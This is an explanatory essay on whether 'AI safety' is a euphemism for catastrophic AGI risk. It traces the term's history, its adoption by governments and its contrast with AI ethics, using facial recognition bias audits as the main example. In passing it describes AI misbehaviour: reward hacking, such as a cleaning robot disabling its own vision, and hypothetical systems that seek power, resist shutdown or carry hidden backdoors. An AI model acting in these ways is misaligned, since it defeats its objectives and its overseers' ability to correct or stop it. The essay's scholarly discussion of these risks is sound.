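# "AI safety" as a euphemism for hypothetical dangers from artificial general intelligence

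## What it means to call "AI safety" a euphemism

"AI safety" is the usual name for research and policy that aims to stop artificial intelligence from doing harm. Large AI companies employ safety teams, and in 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. Someone new to the phrase will probably take it to cover any harm an AI system might do, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a bank's software rejecting loan applicants because of their race. Many people who use the phrase in their work mean preventing a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, from AI systems more capable than any that exist today. Critics call the phrase a euphemism because they think it gives a speculative fear a mild and respectable name.

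The ambiguity confuses even well-informed people. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing who had just taken a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that only months earlier, "AI safety" had seemed more or less synonymous with "AI ethics", the field that studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The term can be unclear in newspapers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used the phrase "AI safety advocates" in a report on paid YouTube videos about the dangers of AI, and readers had to infer from the context that these advocates worry about existential risk.

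Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes this definition to show how little AGI's builders agree on what the term means. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

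An existential risk, in the sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (jbkjr, 2020) points out that this includes futures in which everybody survives but nobody can escape a bad system. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend or, in more ambitious versions, what is good for people. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system. In the scenario that worries people most, somebody builds AGI, it or its successors become superintelligent, alignment fails, people lose control, and the result is an existential catastrophe.

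### The broad meaning and the catastrophic meaning

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini, defines the two uses of the phrase precisely. Under the broad meaning, called the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased hiring software and on keeping chatbots from helping terrorists make a pathogen. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with very large harms from future advanced AI, so bias, privacy and misinformation become minor topics or are excluded.

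Researchers shift between the broad and narrow senses of "AI safety", sometimes within a sentence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote an influential 2021 paper that defines machine learning safety research as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, then adds "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks" ("long-tail" roughly means catastrophic). They also cite a 2022 overview of the field that uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, while acknowledging that "AI safety" is vague enough to have other meanings.

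They describe this slippage using a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members think guides their use of a word, and their operative concept is the one that does guide it, case by case. Asked to define AI safety, many researchers would probably endorse the broad definition, but their judgments about particular cases can depart from it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch, a Berkeley researcher who works on extinction risk, reported having heard many people remark that getting a self-driving car to navigate is "not really AI safety". Anyone who accepts the broad definition and also makes that remark has a broad manifest concept but an operative one limited to catastrophes. This can happen without anyone lying, which matters when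 critics allege that the phrase conceals something.

"Safety" has more than one ordinary meaning, and engineers had a technical sense of the word long before AI researchers took it up. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, summarise that sense as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, judged for a particular system in a particular setting. They argue that AI researchers and governments have stretched the word to include both systemic injustice and existential risk. The claim about injustice is easier to accept than the one about existential risk, since extinction is surely a harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli's reason is that talk of existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which safety engineers have not had to assess. Either way, a critic who says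 that the catastrophic meaning departs from ordinary safety has to say which ordinary sense is the standard, because the everyday sense covers unfair loans far more easily than the engineering sense does.

### Three claims inside the charge

A euphemism is a mild or indirect expression that people use in place of a blunt one, such as "passed away" for "died". In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe "misalignment" as a euphemism when it refers to a biased automated decision that damages somebody's job prospects or credit score. Euphemisms need not deceive, since mourners understand what "passed away" means, so calling "AI safety" a euphemism might only be a comment on tact. Critics normally mean more than that. They make three claims, about reference, evidence and concealment, and any of these could be true even if the others are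 false.

To call "AI safety" a euphemism is to claim that the phrase, in practice, denotes danger from AGI. The charge has no single author, but one of its plainest statements comes from Critch, who shares the fear. In a 2020 interview, Critch said that people worried about extinction "would use AI safety as a euphemism for preventing human extinction risk". Critch was not sure this had been a mistake, because before about 2018 computer scientists found it hard to discuss bad outcomes of their work at all, but said the euphemism had become "a real problem" by 2020.

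There is good evidence that many speakers use "AI safety" to mean hypothetical dangers from artificial general intelligence, but not everyone does. By 2024 officials and companies were using the phrase for nearly everything that might go wrong with AI. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) noted that the remit of the American AI Safety Institute ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the term had always been broad and that others were trying to narrow it. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger (2026), a long-time member of the community that fears extinction, observed that "AI safety" once again serves as shorthand for that fear, although it also covers a larger set of concerns.

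"AGI" is also too narrow, even for people who use "AI safety" in the catastrophic sense. The dangers they list commonly include bioterrorism and cyberattacks, which people might carry out with systems well short of general intelligence. Critch expects the worst trouble to come from many AI systems interacting, each doing roughly what its owner wants, much as air pollution comes from many drivers who each have good reason to drive.

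The evidence claim is that the danger is hypothetical. In *"AI safety" is AI hype*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) makes one of the strongest versions of this claim. She contrasts harms that tech companies already do with "the imaginary 'safety' risks" that a government-commissioned report had asked the public to worry about. This claim doesn't depend on vocabulary, because renaming the field "extinction prevention" would not change the evidence for extinction risk.

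The concealment claim, by contrast, would no longer hold after such a renaming. It holds that the mild word keeps listeners from noticing that the subject is a hypothetical catastrophe, and that this affects attention, money or authority. Torres (2026) asks in *AI Safety, Explained*, "AI 'safety' sounds good, right?" and then argues that most people would not endorse the field's traditional aims. On attention, Kayser-Bril (2026) contends in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that the large AI companies avoid regulation by flooding the public with claims about possible future harms, whereas cigarette makers sowed doubt about known ones. On money, Bristow and colleagues record the worry among AI ethics researchers that funding for existential risk comes at the expense of work on present harms, and that people on the other side sometimes dispute that there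 is an imbalance.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is concerned with who has the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it gives the most detailed account of how concealment might work. Its example is the "safety case", a term from the nuclear and defence industries for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The standard is set externally, often as a number. At the strictest of the four levels engineers use, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. AI companies now use the term for claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or setting a numerical threshold. A defence official who sees the familiar term may conclude that the system meets the familiar standard, and approve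 one with only "a veneer of safety". The company has then in effect decided how much risk is tolerable, a decision Khlaaf and Myers West think belongs to elected bodies.

Khlaaf and Myers West object that an engineering word makes unverifiable claims sound more rigorous than they are, while Torres objects that a pleasant word makes an alarming project sound ordinary. Both objections could be right, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

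Many people who fear extinction want a blunter name than "AI safety", which they would be unlikely to want if they were using the phrase to conceal that fear. jbkjr took up Critch's proposal to say "existential safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans ought to have different names. He even suspected that researchers on bias were broadening the term to smother work against extinction. The concealment claim is more plausible for earlier years. Krueger thinks the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make its concern look legitimate, by grouping it with uncontroversial matters such as cars that do not crash.

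### Three senses of "hypothetical"

Much of the disagreement over evidence comes from the word "hypothetical," which can mean that something has not happened yet, that no good evidence supports it, or that it could not happen.

Both sides agree that the catastrophe has not happened. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* uses "hypothetical" only in this sense when it describes checkpoints on any path to extinction at which "the hypothetical risk becomes more pressing", since a risk that can become more pressing is not impossible. It need not be far off either. Bristow and colleagues object to the label "long term" for these concerns because failures of control might do serious harm within a decade, if they have not done so already.

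A separate charge is that people reason about these dangers without evidence. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, Tech Policy Press, 2025) criticizes policy discussions that rest on hypothetical scenarios nobody has to support with rigorous evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West likewise complain of scenarios "untethered to empirical assessments". They do not object to thinking about accidents in advance. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown no one has ever seen because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to the next. The disagreement is over whether anyone can make comparable estimates for AGI, and the fact that AGI does not yet exist does not settle it.

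The boldest of the three claims is that the danger is impossible. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics researchers tend to think uncontrollable AI is either impossible or has a negligible probability in the foreseeable future. Bender comes close to calling it impossible when she dismisses worries about loss of control as a belief that language models are "about to combust into consciousness". But the arguments for loss of control that Fearnley and Habli describe concern systems that acquire the wrong goals, seek power and resist being switched off. None of this clearly requires consciousness, so the danger could remain even if machines cannot be conscious.

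Writers often shift between senses of "hypothetical" without saying so. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines AGI and superintelligence as "hypothetical systems", which may mean only that nobody has built them. It also objects that talk of existential risk draws attention to "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers", where the word implies that the numbers are made up. That may well be true, but it needs a separate argument. Those who defend concern about these risks also shift between senses. They reply that every disaster is unprecedented until it occurs, which is a fair response to the objection that it has not happened but doesn't address the objection that they have no evidence. Or they show that a scenario is possible and let the audience infer that it is likely.

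The word "hypothetical" can describe the system, its behaviour or the outcome. If a model resisted shutdown in a laboratory test, its behaviour would be an observed fact, but extinction would still be a forecast, and the steps from one to the other would still be debatable.

Critics of the term "AI safety" say it is misleading, because people take it to mean protection from AI in general when the work it describes is about a catastrophe that may never happen. Defenders say concern about a catastrophe that hasn't happened is justified, because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Others, including Harding and Kirk-Giannini, say the term should cover every harm from AI. A person can hold more than one of these positions, because they concern different questions. Critch, for example, thought that extinction risk deserved its own research programme but that "AI safety" was by then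 the wrong name for it.

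## How the phrase "AI safety" came into use and changed

The concealment claim depends partly on why people chose the words "AI safety". Their reasons are easier to find out than motives usually are, because the people who feared AGI argued about names in public.

### From "Friendly AI" to "AGI safety"

Their first name for the subject was "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features that he thought would produce a benevolent artificial mind. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. "Friendly" was a technical term for a machine whose goals would lead it to benefit people, however intelligent it became. The word is also softer than "safety", so the phrase that critics now call a euphemism replaced a gentler one. But few people would have thought "Friendly AI" was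 about car crashes or loan decisions.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the vocabulary of engineering in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2013). He attacked "machine ethics", the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements, and called for "a new science of safety engineering" in its place. As a first task, he challenged researchers to build systems that could prove themselves safe even while redesigning themselves to be more intelligent. No system of the time could do this, so "safety" already referred to catastrophic dangers from hypothetical machines.

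Yampolskiy explained the idea in MIRI's interview *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*. A safety engineer, he said, treats an AI system as a product and asks whether it strictly follows its specification. A military drone has to judge who deserves to die if it chooses its own targets, but not if it finds targets and waits for a person to fire. His interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, doubted that such constraints would hold a machine with general intelligence. Yampolskiy agreed. He thought that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and that nobody should build them, though he did not expect to persuade the world. So one of the first people to attach "safety" to AI used the word in something like the engineers' sense, and admitted that in this sense it did not apply to the machines he feared most. Fearnley and Habli complained about concept creep more than a decade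 later.

In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser (2014) looked for a new name because "Friendly AI" made people think of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, and sounded whimsical for a serious research programme. He thought "ethical AGI" sounded too philosophical. "High-assurance AGI", after the computer scientists' term for the software in autopilots and Mars rovers, implied more assurance than anyone would believe, and "AGI control" might remind people of slavery. He settled on "AGI safety" as the name he disliked least. He wrote that people would find it easier to interpret than "Friendly AI", and he thought it would appeal to the public, who want to be safe, and to governments, which like to announce that they have paid for protection.

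In the comments, a person who was evidently Yudkowsky objected that "safe" was a "technophobic codeword". He wrote that most of MIRI's supporters loved technology, and that to them "safety" was the word campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified food used to demand unlimited spending on tiny risks. He preferred a name with few connotations, perhaps one with a Greek or Latin root.

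Muehlhauser replied that other audiences mattered more than technophiles. He said MIRI needed brilliant researchers, and "Friendly AI" put them off. Another commenter, apparently the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, talked to parts of the British government about AGI, and using "Friendly AI" there would have undermined his case. Muehlhauser thought "AGI safety" would get people to listen, and one could then explain how hard the problem was. He would say "AI safety" to audiences who did not know what "AGI" meant, when being less specific did no harm.

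This exchange is better evidence than any later memoir that people who feared AGI liked the word "safety" because it would be well received. One of them even discusses when to drop the "G" from "AGI". The exchange is much weaker evidence that they intended to mislead. Muehlhauser meant to explain the danger once he had people's attention, and he discussed all this on an open forum. Yudkowsky objected that the word would make them sound like scaremongers, whereas a euphemism usually makes a danger sound milder.

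MIRI soon chose a different term, replacing "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda between late October and 20 November 2014. That November, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of the "value alignment problem".

### The cleaning robot

In 2015 thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. In June 2016 researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which did more than any other document to establish the term "AI safety" within machine learning. *Concrete Problems* was about accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer had some objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results".

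"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five problems with a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (side effects). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to answer a question about every object, so it has to learn from occasional answers (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). What it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

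Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly chosen objective. Scalable oversight matters when the designers know what they want but cannot practically check for it often. Problems with safe exploration and distributional shift can arise even when the objective is good, because of how the machine learns or what it has learned from.

None of this requires a superintelligence, and Amodei and colleagues preferred to discuss accidents without one. They wrote that most public discussion of accidents had focused on superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, and that this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". But they also named MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as groups working on some of the same problems more philosophically, and they hoped their own work would help against risks "both short- and long-term". They said larger accidents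 were harder to gauge than small ones but still worth preparing for.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is less clear about whether bias is a safety problem. Its introduction supports work on fairness and privacy but describes accidents as "another class of problem". Near the end, the paper lists fairness and privacy again, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". Either side of the later dispute over this question could quote the paper.

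Three people announced the paper on 22 June 2016. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* on Google's research blog, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and offered practical engineering instead, although he too called the five problems "minor issues today". Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* on the Future of Life Institute's website, called the problems relevant to "both near-term and long-term AI safety". Holden Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for Open Philanthropy, a large funder now known as Coefficient Giving, recommended the paper to anyone who wondered whether reducing the risks from advanced AI was tractable. He disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation. None of them misdescribed the paper,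 but people who read only Google's post would not have learned that a funder worried about advanced AI was so pleased with it.

The accident framing also left some problems out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original paper's problems to real cases and looks for what the framework fails to address. The definition of an accident excludes systems that do harm by working as designed, such as cameras a government installs to track its opponents. Amodei and colleagues would have classed this as "abuse", which they left to others.

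### Krueger's recollection, and the split in 2020

Krueger, who thinks the community adopted "AI safety" partly to look legitimate, cites *Concrete Problems* as his example of how the phrase broadened. He says the broadening partly worked. When he joined Britain's AI Safety Institute as one of its two research directors, the other, Yarin Gal, described his own field as AI safety but would not add the word "existential". The phrase had attracted people who did not share the original fear, so those who did needed another word.

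People tried several terms, and for a while they spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. This division grouped fairness with preventing car crashes, although different researchers worked on each. It also implied that extinction was distant, which Krueger never believed. In his 2021 doctoral thesis he wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work against existential risk, and that "AI alignment" was now more popular and more specific. The connotations have shifted again since then. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years ago.

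Roughly speaking, people introduced "existential safety" to restore precision after "AI safety" had become vague. "Alignment" was already in use before then, having replaced "Friendly AI" by late 2014. It spread widely only in 2018, when a newsletter and then an online forum took it for their names.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) explicitly distinguishes safety from existential safety. It says that AI in 2020 posed no existential risk because its capabilities and uses were too limited, but that it did pose safety problems, such as self-driving cars that might kill someone. Solutions to these problems would help prevent extinction if they still worked on far more capable systems. A solution that stopped working could be worse than useless, because people would keep trusting it.

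Critch and Krueger observed that people do not often count unfairness as a safety problem, because it seldom threatens anybody's body or property directly. They thought it could still threaten existential safety if AI gained much more influence over the world, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public now. An ethical problem could therefore become an existential safety problem without ever having been a safety problem in the ordinary sense. They also denied that the danger had to come from AGI, since they thought AI could conceivably cause extinction "without ever achieving human-level intelligence".

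The 2020 preface to *ARCHES* is also a useful check on Krueger's memory. In it, he and Critch gave four possible reasons why technical researchers had written so little about existential risk. One was that science fiction had made the topic embarrassing for academics, which fits his later story about legitimacy. But another was that most of the relevant work also bears on smaller problems, so researchers explain it in terms of those problems "for the sake of concreteness". Critch and Krueger called this "a feature, not a bug", and it is an innocent explanation of papers like *Concrete Problems*.

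Krueger was close to these events, and Amodei and colleagues thanked him for detailed feedback on their paper. But he did not co-write it, and he offers his account of the motive as his own view, a decade later. He also has some stake in that account, because he co-wrote the report that argued for the newer term. His date needs adjusting, since Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser were already using "AI safety" before 2015.

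Muehlhauser's post makes the recollection more credible because it shows a leading figure weighing the appeal of "safety" to researchers and governments at around the time in question. Together, the two sources support a modest version of the concealment claim. Some people who feared extinction liked a phrase that others could accept without sharing that fear, so a student or an official could have supported "AI safety" without knowing what its promoters feared most. Listeners could miss this fear even if nobody meant to hide it, and neither source shows that anyone tried to.

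Specialists took up the newer term, "AI existential safety". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research on the most likely ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and includes arguments that existing lists of technical problems are misguided. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), by Burden and colleagues, is a history of "AI existential safety" as a distinct subject. Usage elsewhere was inconsistent. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "trustworthy AI, responsible AI, beneficial AI, friendly AI, ethical AI, safe AI" as rival terms and takes "AI safety" to refer mainly to technical work.

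### Governments take up the word

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The claim is not a euphemism, since it names extinction directly and the word "safety" appears only in the publisher's name.

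That November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also called for attention to fairness, privacy and bias, but listed these beside safety, as if they were separate matters.

Britain and the United States announced their AI Safety Institutes within about a week of each other, but they had different ideas of what "AI safety" meant. The British government tasked its institute with minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Kamala Harris, then vice president, announced the American institute in a speech in London on 1 November. She also challenged the word "existential", asking whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan.

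Alondra Nelson complained to Albergotti that others were narrowing the term, citing Britain's institute and its technical questions about future systems. Nelson said Harris had kept the broad meaning by including consumer fraud and the surveillance of workers. Nelson exaggerates a real contrast, since the British government's founding plan for its institute also proposed testing models for biased outputs and harm to privacy.

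### The quarrel of 2024

In early March 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, held a panel on what belonged under "AI safety". Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and conservatives were treating this as proof that AI companies had a political agenda. One person at the meeting told Albergotti about a concern that officials would make AI safety synonymous with "woke AI" by putting content moderation under the same heading as bioweapons.

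Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, called the mixing of terms "purposeful" and blamed people obsessed with diversity. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said more mildly, "It's better to just be more precise about the concerns that you have". He said people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, and people worried about the open release of powerful models should talk about that. By the same reasoning, people on his own side who mean extinction should say so, as his institute had already done in a published definition.

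Albergotti and Nelson also disagreed about the history. Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" had been the colloquial term of a small group worried about catastrophe. According to Nelson, academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had worked out what safe algorithms required, and their definition was always broad. Nelson is right that technology companies used the word "safety" independently of this group, since their trust and safety teams dealt with problems such as pornography and harassment. But the evidence favours Albergotti on the full phrase "AI safety". Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser used it about AGI, and as late as 2020 Critch and Krueger reported that people did not often consider unfairness an AI safety problem. Chatbots probably did much to merge the two uses, because a company had to stop the same product from producing slurs and from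 explaining how to make a nerve agent.

### "Security", "Standards" and "Super Intelligence"

Others rejected the word "safety" altogether. In *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt had popularised "safetyism", their name for a culture that puts safety above every other value, and people who wanted faster AI development made the same complaint about AI. The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a single campaign against technology. This grouped AI ethics with AI safety, although by Aaronson's account people in the two fields despised each other. Krueger imagines future historians trying to work out why ethicists and accelerationists each took the safety people for members of the other group.

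By 2025 this hostility had reached governments. France called its successor to the Bletchley meeting the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety".

Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government thus dropped both the word "safety" and the part of its meaning that Nelson had defended in the quarrel of 2024, though Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change. The institute continued to address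 the risk of losing control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

On 3 June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and his department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Some of these harms were still hypothetical, since nobody had used AI to release a pathogen. "Demonstrable" presumably means that testers can measure whether a model would help somebody release one.

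Krueger thinks that the Trump administration and technology interests conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss widespread worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He adds that this was easier because early safety work on language models had concentrated on racial and gender bias. If he is also right about 2015, broadening the phrase made it respectable at first but later made it easier to attack. The word "safety" is still in use, however, including in the title of the international report on AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

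On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?* that the order does not change the legal definition of AI. The new official term therefore also covers ordinary systems, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. Officials who want to discuss systems far more capable than people will need a different term.

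In the same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety (2026) reported in its newsletter, *AISN #81*, that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards. Muehlhauser had wanted a word that would get people to listen before they heard about the danger, but now people inside a leading company were talking about extinction directly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged the risk from current models to be low.

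## What AI ethics studies and how it differs from AI safety

While people who feared AGI were looking for a name, other researchers were recording what AI systems were already doing to people. Their field, AI ethics, grew out of work on biased algorithms. It draws on law, critical theory (which studies how social arrangements keep some groups in power), and science and technology studies (which examines how technologies and institutions shape each other). Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, began in 2018.

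FAccT stands for Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the research under each heading. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models. Accountability researchers ask who is legally or institutionally responsible when a system harms somebody. Transparency researchers try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. The field also covers subjects its name doesn't suggest, such as the treatment of the low-paid workers who label training data. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes the field as distinctive for focusing on the experiences of affected communities, though "with various levels of rigour and success".

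"AI ethics" is a misleading name too. Bristow and colleagues point out that people often take it to mean a checklist of faults in models, which is much narrower than moral philosophy. Many who fear extinction are motivated by the view that we owe a great deal to people in the distant future, which is itself an ethical theory.

### Face recognition, from 2018 to 2026

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the field's best-known study, tested three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from photographs. It found large differences between groups that an average over all faces would have hidden. No system got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but the worst got 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong. MIT News gave the other two systems' error rates for darker-skinned women as 20.8% and 34.5%. For the women with the darkest skin, two of the systems were wrong more than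 46% of the time, little better than chance.

Face recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the latest tests by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology still found gaps between groups (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

British police could harm people by acting on facial recognition errors like those found in tests. They run about 25,000 searches a month, comparing faces from CCTV or phones with about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test by government scientists of the algorithm behind these searches. They used pictures of 401 people, including police cadets and people from acting agencies, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs.

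One test of a police facial recognition algorithm used pictures of people who were not in the database, so any match was false. The algorithm gives each match a similarity score, and the police can set a minimum. At a minimum of 0.8, the algorithm returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. A false match puts at risk someone in the database who looks similar to the person in the CCTV picture, not the person in the picture.

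At a minimum of 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but the algorithm found the right person in about 92% of searches instead of nearly all of them. Somebody had to decide how many missed suspects to accept in order to keep innocent people out of investigations. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. The software was also old, and its supplier told the trade publication Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced the bias. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told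 the ICO earlier, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office had published its own *Summary* (2025) of the tests the day before the regulator's statement. It wrote that the bias appeared only "in a limited set of circumstances" and that people checked every match. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at the pictures and treat any match as a lead that needs other evidence. The Home Office had also bought a new algorithm, and it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on a story in the Guardian, summarises what the inspectors found that November. Some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. The algorithm was still more likely to flag people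 from ethnic minorities wrongly.

This is among the best-documented present harms, but it still involves some inference. The laboratory counted false matches, and the inspectors found officers who misused them, but neither finding shows how many innocent people the police arrested. Inferring that some were arrested is a small step, since police do arrest people on mistaken identifications.

### The two fields compared

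The table sets AI ethics beside AI safety in the catastrophic meaning. It describes tendencies, and plenty of researchers fit neither column.

| | AI ethics | AI safety (catastrophic meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms | Discrimination, surveillance, exploitation of workers | Loss of control, mass-casualty attacks, extinction |
| To whom | Particular groups, often already disadvantaged | Everybody, including future generations |
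| When | Now, and for as long as the effects last | After AI becomes more capable, perhaps within years |
| Evidence | Audits of systems in use, legal cases, testimony | Experiments on models, theoretical arguments, forecasts |
| Cause of failure | Institutions that encode inequality | Badly specified objectives, or systems that learn the wrong goals |
| Who is responsible | Whoever builds, buys or uses the system | Developers, though competition limits their choices |
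| Remedy | Regulation, redress, a say for those affected, sometimes no system at all | Methods for aligning, monitoring and stopping AI, or slower development |

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers, about half from each field. Only the ethics papers covered racial disparity, facial recognition and people's inability to appeal decisions, while only the safety papers covered catastrophic risk, backdoors hidden in models and what the world might be like after AGI. The choice of sources partly explains this contrast, because the ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, and most of the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual authors.

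The same study shows that the two fields can study the same topic for different purposes. Researchers in both want to know why a model produced a particular output. AI ethics researchers often want this so that somebody refused a loan can understand the decision and do something about it, while AI safety researchers want it so that engineers can monitor and control the model. Both also study governance, which ethics researchers mostly treat as a way to assign liability and safety researchers as a way to make systems robust.

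The disagreement about evidence is harder to settle. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) propose that everyone use the ordinary tools of risk management, which combine an event's probability with its consequences. They tentatively class extinction as unlikely but enormous in its impact, and discrimination as almost certain but smaller. They point out that a chemical company can plan for spills this year and for the end of its business model at the same time. But they admit that many people in AI ethics regard the choice of which risks to quantify as political and would not take part in such an assessment.

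The chart's ranking depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. If eight billion people are at risk, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.001% chance to 80,000. By contrast, anyone with the photographs and the software can check the rate of false matches.

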